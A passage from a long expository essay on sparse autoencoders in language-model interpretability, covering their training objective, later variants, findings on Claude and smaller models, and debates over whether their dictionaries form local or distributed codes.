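The first term is the squared reconstruction error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that without this term, the encoder could produce sparse labels unrelated to the activations. The second term, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activation of the latents, and λ controls its weight.

Without the penalty, a wide SAE could copy its input. In the example, four latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can rebuild any vector exactly, whatever the features are. The penalty discourages copying. "Happy" at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 in the copying dictionary but only 1 if it has its own latent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as a competition in which a latent's activation has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty. Since the number of latents is limited, the dictionary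 with the lowest penalty is one whose directions match patterns that recur in the data.

The penalty also makes the latents' activations slightly too low. With λ = 0.2, a "cat" activation of 2 would rebuild x perfectly for a loss of 0.4, but an activation of 1.9 gives a reconstruction error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.38, for a total of 0.39. Rescaling can also reduce the penalty, since doubling the length of a column of W_d and halving its latent's activation halves that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues prevented this in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an Anthropic study of a small language model, by fixing the length of every column at 1.

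The encoder rows in the example differ from the latents' directions, which keeps "cat" and "happy" from interfering. Bricken and colleagues found that trained encoders also tilt the rows of similar latents apart. Neel Nanda, who replicated the study on another model, found that a latent's encoder row and its direction typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 would mean they point the same way.

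The loss does not measure meaning or how the network uses its activations. The SAE can also separate only what the data separates. If every cat in the data were happy, a single latent for happy cats would give a loss of 1.79, compared with 2 for separate "cat" and "happy" latents, and further training would not separate the two.

### Why this method, and what later versions change

Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes but chose the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of the model's own MLP layer, so the two should be about equally good at recovering features.

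They had first tried to train language models with activations so sparse that the neurons would be readable without a dictionary. This failed even when only one neuron could be active at a time, and a small example shows why. Suppose a single on-off neuron helps predict the next token, and each of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time, but otherwise three tokens are equally likely, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that mixes two unrelated features, even though nothing is in superposition.

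The result is a sparse code with unselective units, which the connectionists had already warned about. An SAE is less prone to this problem because it is trained to reconstruct activations with minimal squared error rather than to predict tokens.

Another practical difficulty is that some latents stop responding to any input during training. Bricken and colleagues checked for these "dead" latents at four points and reset each one to point toward an activation vector that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Later researchers changed other parts of the training method.

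| Variant | What changes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | a reading passes unchanged above a threshold and becomes zero below it | strong readings no longer come out low |
| TopK | only the k largest readings stay on, with no L1 penalty | direct control of sparsity |
| Matryoshka | the latents form nested groups, and the smaller groups must also rebuild the vector without the rest | some latents stay general |
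| transcoder | latents computed from a sublayer's input rebuild its output | latents describe a computation |
| cross-layer transcoder | one set of latents helps to rebuild the outputs of many layers | fewer duplicates across layers |

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes JumpReLU latents as nearly on-off, like discrete semantic features. That fits their sharp threshold, but their activations still vary in strength above it.

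Transcoders make the larger change, because they imitate a step of the network's processing and not just its state. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod cautions against making too much of this contrast, since SAEs and transcoders both begin by encoding their input as a set of latents, and in practice the two sets overlap a good deal. A transcoder gives more weight to whatever the sublayer it imitates works on. If that sublayer dealt mostly with word endings, so would the transcoder's latents, while an SAE would still have to describe everything in the activation vector.

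### Four thousand latents from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied one of the simplest language models that have neurons, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight per neuron. Of these, they set aside 168 dead latents and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

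One of the remaining latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. No neuron responds similarly. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and its three largest weights are negative.

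One member of the team checked whether other latents were as readable by scoring latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores ran from 0 to 14 and were higher when a specific description fitted both the activating inputs and the effects on the model's output. The team sampled activations of all strengths, because earlier work had often looked only at the strongest. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. The sample was small, with one rater and 162 latents and neurons in all, but automated scoring by a language model also scored the latents higher.

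The team also measured how much of the MLP's contribution the dictionary captured. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as deleting the activations did, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 latents, trained with the same penalty, recovered 94.5%.

Such percentages can make an SAE look better than it is, because deleting a whole layer is a very low standard for comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring the damage by how much training it would undo. By that estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream usually left the model predicting text no better than one trained with a tenth of the compute, and sometimes a hundredth. Bushnaq added that an SAE could miss most of a model's features and still raise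 the loss only slightly.

### Thirty-four million latents from a production model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that March. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The share of dead latents rose with dictionary size, from 2% in the smallest to 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

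Many latents stood for things with names, such as Albert Einstein, Rwanda and the Golden Gate Bridge. Some responded to the same thing in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the dictionaries only on text. Others were more abstract. One responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. As in the smaller model, few latents duplicated neurons. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3.

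The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, or roughly one mention in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

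### The method in 2026

By the end of 2026, complete decomposition was no longer the main goal of the two teams that had done much of this work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how they interact, but it now puts more weight on research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

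Newer tools interpret activations in other ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the latents with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation vector in words, another rebuilds the vector from the description, and the two are trained together. The "dictionary" is a human language, which represents most things by combining words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refined the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there.

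Other researchers have returned to studying neurons. Arora and colleagues had already built neuron circuits about as small as circuits built from latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that setting the weakest 92% of its neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function, and another model, given a short description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

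In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons that led researchers to SAEs. A neuron in a recent language model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these as two poles. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles seem to have one main function, and another 7% seem to have two related ones.

These figures look very different from the median score of 0 in 2023. The models and tools have changed since then, and so has the standard. The rater in 2023 considered weak activations as well as strong ones, while Cammarata concentrates on the strong ones and counts related uses as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", and Cammarata counts these as a single job. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on such choices. Counting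 the things a latent stands for involves the same choices.

### One bridge, many latents

Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary has a latent whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. In each of several languages, this latent also had the highest average activation on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. But a single token can activate dozens or even hundreds of latents. The table shows six latents from an imaginary dictionary, with made-up activations for three landmarks. The first four resemble latents that the team found in dictionaries of different sizes.

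| Latent | Golden Gate Bridge | Brooklyn Bridge | Alcatraz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| transport infrastructure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| tourist attractions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| San Francisco | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| end of a proper name | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| travel story | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This code is local by Page's test for the Golden Gate Bridge, because one latent responds to that bridge more than to anything else, but not for the Brooklyn Bridge or Alcatraz, which have no such latent. It is distributed for all three by Hinton and colleagues' definition, because it represents each landmark as a pattern over latents shared with the others.

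The pattern would also identify the bridge without the bridge's own latent. The remaining activations (2, 2, 2, 1, 1) still describe a tourist attraction in San Francisco that carries traffic, and they still differ from those of the other two landmarks. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about New York City, since a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would be enough to specify it. A missing latent therefore does not mean that the activations lack the information.

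### One latent for each thing

The claim that each latent stands for one thing is best supported for strong activations. The Golden Gate latent is weakly active for other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and the Arabic latent is weakly active for much non-Arabic text. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model may use weak activation to represent low confidence or a loose association, that the SAE may have placed the direction slightly wrong, or that other features may interfere. A localist could accept the first explanation, since the word unit for "blue" in the 1981 reading model is also partly active for "blur". The other explanations would mean that the latent is an imprecise estimate of a feature.

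The converse, that each thing has one latent, is more clearly false. Many London boroughs have no latent, while Arabic script has several. When the main Arabic latent does not respond to the prefix "al-" (roughly "the"), another latent does. One of the larger dictionaries for the same small model has over a hundred latents for the English word "the", each for a different kind of text. Larger dictionaries generally split the latents of smaller ones.

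Having several latents for one thing doesn't necessarily make a code distributed, since most localists would accept fifty copies of the same unit. But the Arabic latents aren't copies, because each covers only some of the occurrences of Arabic. The code therefore looks local for things like "the prefix *al-*", while Arabic script is represented only by the latents together. The dictionary has latents for things at many levels of detail, and only some of these are things people would think to list.

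### More latents than dimensions

With a dictionary of 4,096 directions in a space of 512 dimensions, many different lists of latent activations produce the same vector. In linear algebra, a basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, and every vector has one set of coordinates in it. Such a dictionary is therefore not a basis, although people often call it an "overcomplete basis" or a new set of axes.

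For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three activations doesn't change the activation vector they rebuild. The lists (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 4) all stand for the same point. The L1 penalty selects (1, 0, 0) because its total is the smallest, but the activation vector alone doesn't determine which list to use.

A latent's activation has to be inferred, whereas a neuron's can be recorded. The encoder estimates which sparse set of latent activations produced the vector, and a different penalty or encoder can give a different estimate. The early localists did not have this problem when they said that a unit was active. A dictionary does overcome Feldman's objection that a change of axes allows too few concepts, but it relies on an assumption about sparseness to determine which latents are active.

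The assumption may be reasonable. If the features really are sparse and their directions overlap little, most of the alternative lists are much longer than the right one, and an encoder can usually find a list close to the right one.

### Parts of the network, or of an instrument

Bricken and colleagues ask whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of features or features are a convenient description added afterwards. They take no position, though they think their results suggest that features have some existence beyond a single model.

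Their evidence is fairly good. When the team randomly shuffled the model's trained weights and trained an SAE on the result, it found many latents for single tokens and others it could not interpret, so the readable latents do not come from the text alone. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, produced similar latents. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron.

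The latents' effects are stronger evidence, because the SAE receives no information about the model's output. The Arabic latent's direction mostly makes Arabic characters more likely to come next, which would be an odd coincidence if the latent described only the input. Templeton and colleagues also changed what Claude wrote by turning latents up or down.

Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score alone is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own directions. The dictionaries trained on Claude's activations also left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Tigges and colleagues call a learned dictionary a "proxy" and prefer neurons because they let researchers study the model directly.

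Plaut and McClelland's deletion test illustrates the difference. The reading model had a single unit for the word "time" that could be deleted, but the one-layer transformer has no such unit for Arabic. Researchers can subtract the Arabic latent's direction from the activations, but that changes dozens of neurons, most of which also have other functions. Arabic depends mainly on a few latents in the SAE but is spread over many neurons in the transformer.

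The most plausible reading is that the network's later computations depend on some of the directions, but that the list of latents is a product of the method. Researchers choose the number of latents and the strength of the penalty, and those choices help determine which directions are on the list.

### A local code along learned axes

The case for calling the dictionary a local code starts with Page's test, which allows other units to be active at the same time. Latents for thousands of people, places and kinds of error seem to pass this test, and larger dictionaries add latents for rarer things. On this view, the code is local, as the localists thought, and their only mistake was expecting to find it in single neurons.

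The relation between frequency and dictionary size suggests an answer to the problem of Bowers's toast. A thing gets a latent if it comes up often enough, so toast would have one and a particular piece of toast that someone once ate would not. But this threshold only determines what the dictionary includes. The network also represents things that fall below it, since Claude can name London boroughs that have no latent.

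The latents for "the" provide a more technical argument. A compositional code would have one latent for "the" and another for physics, and turn both on for "the" in a physics text. Bricken and colleagues call the alternative, a separate latent for "the" in physics, a local code, and they think the model probably uses such codes to some extent. In a one-layer model, the effects of latents on the output roughly add up. Separate latents could therefore only add a push towards words that follow "the" to a push towards physics words, whereas a latent for the combination can more sharply favour particular continuations, such as "Lagrangian" or "gauge". Adding separate effects is also why a linear readout of Thorpe's semi-local code could not select only green squares and red circles.

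However, the penalty also favours latents that represent combinations of features. Suppose "the" and "physics" have directions at right angles and each is present at strength 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if two latents represent them, but only √2, or about 1.41, if one latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same vector. An SAE with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by giving common combinations their own latents, even if the network composes them from independent parts. TopK has a similar bias, since one latent uses less of the quota than two. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may favour such latents too strongly. Finding many narrow latents is therefore weaker evidence for localism than it first appears.

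### A sparse code over many features

The PDP group often described a concept as a pattern over "microfeatures", properties finer than the things people usually name. A list of active latents fits that description quite well. Each token activates many latents, most latents are active for many different tokens, and existing latents can represent a new combination, such as a travel story about a rare bridge. If the parts are independent, the dictionary is a much larger version of Thorpe's semi-local code.

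*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes the old debate as one between sparse and distributed coding, and puts the single-neuron recordings on the sparse side. But a code can be both sparse and distributed, so sparsity alone does not make a sparse autoencoder localist. Three hundred latents out of 12 million is about one in 40,000, a far smaller share than the two biological neurons in a thousand that Plaut and McClelland cite for the medial temporal lobe, yet it is still a pattern of 300 elements.

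Grindrod gives a real example from the one-layer model, the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth" from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Four latents account for nearly all of the activity the published tool displays. The table gives each latent's activation as a percentage of the highest value it reaches on any text.

| Latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| forms of the verb "grow" | 45% |
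| words that tend to precede "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| verbs that involve the body | 8% |

Together, the four latents represent a form of "grow" that a speaker uses about himself in connection with a part of the body. No single latent stands for this use of the word, and all of them help represent many others, as in a distributed code. But the "grow" latent seems to carry most of the meaning by itself, as a localist would expect. Grindrod chose the example because so few latents were active, and says that most tokens activate more, including some that are hard to connect with the word's meaning.

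Two facts weaken the comparison with microfeatures. Many latents are no finer than ordinary named concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents also do not always combine like independent parts. In Bolik and colleagues' experiments, putting adjectives before a noun switched off many of the latents that had been active for the noun alone. A pattern whose elements depend so much on context is still distributed, and Smolensky expected concepts to behave this way, but its elements do not combine as neatly as Thorpe's colours and shapes.

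Colin and others (2024) use "distributed" in yet another sense. They apply it to the codes of learned dictionaries, in contrast to the "local" codes of single neurons, because each direction is spread over many neurons. This use agrees with Plaut and McClelland's test, and the same code can still be called local with respect to latents.

### Do latents carry basic meanings?

Sparse dictionaries also bear on an older question about what gives words their meaning. Grindrod and others had argued that language models suggest a form of holism, the view that words mean what they do partly because of their relations to other words. In these models, words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and a word's neighbours matter rather than its absolute position. The latents suggest that "king" may instead get its meaning from parts such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, each with a meaning of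 its own. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed a theory of this kind in 1963, though Fodor later rejected it.

One argument is that latents must be what a vector is made of, because an SAE rebuilds the vector by adding them up. Grindrod answers with an analogy. If we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and a stock of common strips could rebuild many words. But the strips are parts of the printed shapes and have nothing to do with what the words mean. Likewise, rebuilding a vector from latents doesn't show that the latents are units of meaning. Latents are readable, unlike the strips, and this helps the case for them, but it is a separate argument.

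Grindrod then looks at what the latents stand for. A random sample from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, included references to salt, air conditioning systems, sports injuries and pilot credentials. These are too specific to be the basic meanings from which others are built. A dictionary with millions of latents can have more entries than the language has words, in which case nothing forces the SAE to find a small set of basic meanings. Matryoshka SAEs, which encourage general latents, did not produce an obvious list of them either.

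Fodor's objection to definitions raises a further puzzle. If *coloured* is part of the meaning of "red", removing it should leave the rest of the meaning, but it is hard to think of anything that is red in every respect except being coloured. The puzzle is worse for latents because their activations come in degrees. Halving the activation of *royal* in "king" is easy, but it is unclear what the result would mean.

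Grindrod concludes that latents are meaningful items at the same level as words, not smaller parts from which words get their meanings. Like words, latents lie near others with related meanings. Templeton and colleagues found, for example, that the neighbours of the Golden Gate latent include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio. A holist can therefore add latents to the same network of relations as words. This argument works only if the features are countable, because a network has separate nodes, whereas there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*.

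That reply is plausible for salt and air conditioning but harder to extend to shades of colour or degrees of confidence, and Grindrod allows that some meanings may be continuous. The rest of the argument succeeds against the idea that latents are atoms of meaning, but it doesn't settle whether the code is local or distributed. A localist needs latents that respond selectively, and the PDP group needed elements that take part in many patterns, but neither position requires those elements to be atoms of meaning.

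### Stating the level

A third position is that a code can't be called "local" or "distributed" until someone specifies which elements represent which things. Hinton defined the distinction as a relation between two kinds of description, and a dictionary adds a new kind of element without removing the old one. The answer therefore differs depending on which elements are paired with which things.

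| Elements | Things | Code |
|---|---|---|
| neurons of the one-layer model | Arabic script | distributed, with sizeable weights on 27 neurons |
| latents of the one-layer model | Arabic script | a few latents, each covering part of it |
| latents of the largest Claude dictionary | the Golden Gate Bridge | local by Page's test |
| latents of the largest Claude dictionary | London boroughs | a latent for about 60% of them |
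| latents of any of these dictionaries | whole sentences | distributed |

This position is right about the words, and it explains how some researchers can call a dictionary local and others can call the same dictionary distributed without disagreeing about any measurement. The choice between the two descriptions is still partly an empirical question, because once researchers fix the elements and the things represented, experiments can show that a description is wrong. The search for London boroughs, for example, showed that not every familiar place has a latent.

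It also leaves open an empirical question about the network. When Claude processes the sentence about the bridge, later layers could rely on the bridge's own direction, on the combination of "San Francisco", "tourist attraction" and "transport", or on both. Removing the bridge's direction should leave the model unable to identify which bridge the sentence is about if later layers rely on that direction, but should have little effect if they rely on the combination.

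## Whether there is one correct dictionary

A local code needs a list of the things that get units. McClelland and Rumelhart wrote that list themselves for their 1981 reading model. They wanted the model to recognise words, so they gave it a unit for each word and set its connections by hand. Plaut and McClelland later replied to the localists that modellers should let training determine what the units represent and then find out what that is, rather than stipulate the units themselves.

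Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to meet this demand, since researchers don't specify that a latent should represent, say, the Golden Gate Bridge. But researchers still choose the number of latents, how sparse they are and the random weights from which training starts. If a network has one true set of features and SAEs find it, those choices should matter little. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its features don't break down into simpler ones.

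### What a larger dictionary adds

In Bricken and colleagues' small model, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, which responded to letters, digits and encoded ASCII. If larger dictionaries only split latents in this way, a researcher could treat them as more detailed versions of the same list.

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They then "stitched" latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already captured that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They could not test every combination, so they used a shortcut that predicted the result fairly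 well. They classed a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activated this latent, the smallest SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the second-smallest SAE's error was only 13% higher. Small dictionaries therefore leave out some features, in addition to using coarser categories.

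The other latents resembled those in the smaller SAE, but some resembled several at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To test whether such latents were combinations, the team trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

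This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic, but it does not identify the atoms. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its size was also a researcher's choice. Some of its decompositions are odd, such as the one for the Android operating system, which includes Californian cities. Its meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so "Einstein" is a single latent in a large dictionary but a combination of latents in a small one.

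### General latents with holes in them

Splitting leaves latents that are easy to understand. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a less obvious problem. One latent for Gemma 2 2B seems to detect tokens that start with "S", but it doesn't activate on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" activates instead. This latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

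The team checked this by asking the model for the first letter of "short". Deleting the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than deleting any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, deleting the latent had no significant effect, which showed that it had absorbed part of the general first-letter latent.

The sparsity penalty explains why: as with "the" in physics texts, it is lower when one latent represents a combination than when two latents represent its parts. But absorption, unlike a latent for "the" in physics, takes up no extra place in the dictionary, because "short" always starts with "S" and the latent for "short" can always include that letter.

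Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as a share of the tokens whose first letter a probe detects correctly. A token counts as absorbed if all of the letter's own latents stay off and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This measure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where the letter's latents are only weakened. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. In a benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every type of SAE but worsened absorption for every type except Matryoshka.

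For anyone reading a dictionary as a local code, an inactive latent is weak evidence that its feature is absent. The reader also can't guess from the latent's label when the latent will be inactive even though the feature is present.

### What an optimal dictionary contains

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that both splitting and absorption follow from the training objective. The theory concerns the best sparse dictionary for a set of activation vectors, without the limits of a one-step encoder. One result is that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only while another is active.

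Suppose "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. We can tilt the labrador direction slightly by adding a small fraction ε of the dog direction. Whenever "labrador" is active, we then lower the dog activation by ε times the labrador activation. The reconstruction stays the same, and no activation has to become negative because "dog" was already on. After we rescale the tilted direction to length 1, the penalty has changed by about

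−ε(1 − cos θ)

for each unit of labrador activation, where θ is the angle between the two directions. This is a saving unless the directions coincide, so the original pair cannot be optimal.

A dictionary can avoid the problem by splitting "dog" into one latent per breed, or by keeping a "dog" latent that stays off for labradors, which is called absorption. Dorrell points out that absorption amounts to splitting with a category for "other dogs". The objective would remove a clean general "dog" latent whether or not the network represents dogs in general, so we can't tell from the latent's absence whether the network does.

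Splitting also doesn't naturally stop at some level of meaning. Replacing two latents with one lowers the sparsity penalty for any activation vector that uses both, so with unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary can give each activation vector its own latent. Vectors that lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias can share a latent, and vectors too close to the bias to be worth encoding need none. Such a dictionary would be an extreme local code and would not show what different inputs have in common. A useful dictionary therefore depends on someone limiting the number of latents.

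To test the theory on a real SAE, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a dictionary for GPT-2 and found none that broke the condition. This is encouraging, but the condition is only necessary for optimality, so a poor dictionary may meet it too.

### The same data, a different random start

Dictionaries can differ even when their size and training data are the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with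 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs of 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some of the unshared ones were also clearly interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match responded to groups of characters inside longer words.

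Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the same problem with 96 SAEs of 16,384 latents each, all trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar direction, again using a threshold of 0.7. On average, about 75% did. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model was different and the test ignored the encoder. In the table, a latent is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

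| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The oldest type of sparse autoencoder is the most reproducible but gives the worst reconstructions. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

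Removing stable latents also did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to surface details, and 39% of their automatic descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

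The unstable latents covered similar regions of activation space from run to run, so they were not simply noise. To show how this can happen, the team made a small artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs trained from different starting points nearly always found the other 80. They also found the plane, but a latent for one of the 20 features reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. When many features share a few dimensions, different sets of directions describe them about equally well, much as we could rotate the axes for "green" and "square" without losing anything.

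The pattern is less clear in GPT-2, where the unstable directions spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That is not a narrow region, and Gerasimov and colleagues accept that crowding may not explain every unstable latent.

### Directions that barely leave their random start

If dictionaries find a network's own directions, they should do much better than dictionaries prevented from finding them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version, they gave each latent a random starting direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or above throughout training. They trained everything else as usual. The table compares this version with fully trained SAEs.

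| Test | Kept near random start | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Predicting when a latent is active from its description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with the single best latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the last test, the researchers might move latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then says that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French.

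These results undermine the tests, but "near random" understates how far the latents could move. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, and turning it 37 degrees can bring its cosine similarity with that feature to about 0.6. When the team fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Concept detection hardly suffered, but with tens of thousands of latents, one of them is likely to track a common concept by chance.

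Shi and colleagues add that the editing test did not distinguish between methods in two other settings, where all scores were close to 0.5. In a test that required precise control over how GPT-2 identifies the person a sentence refers to, fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method, and that seems right.

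Seed comparisons give another reason not to treat all directions as arbitrary. Two latents that start in unrelated random directions and turn towards the same feature, each staying within the 0.8 limit, reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.36 with each other. Latents in GPT-2 had to reach 0.7 to count as stable, so training must have moved many of the stable ones much further. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, where few latents were stable but automatic descriptions of the latents still scored well. Stability therefore reflects something about the trained network that readable descriptions may not.

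### When the true features can be recovered

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that true features are recoverable under the right conditions. They treat data as generated by hidden variables, such as whether a scene contains an elephant. An unknown process turns these variables into images, and a network turns the images into activation vectors. Both steps are highly nonlinear. But according to results from identifiability theory, which studies when data determine their hidden causes, the two steps together can be linear if the network is trained to classify.

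If a network represents hidden variables linearly, each variable has a direction, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions. As long as few variables are active at once, compressed sensing can recover their values from the activation vector. The recovered list matches the true one except for its order. Klindt and colleagues illustrated the linearity by adding a vision model's activation vectors for pictures of an elephant and of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture of both.

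The argument needs several assumptions, and trained models satisfy them only in part, if at all:

- The data come from a fixed list of variables. Klindt and colleagues call this somewhat controversial. It also means that the theory can't show that such a list exists, which is what a localist would most like to know.
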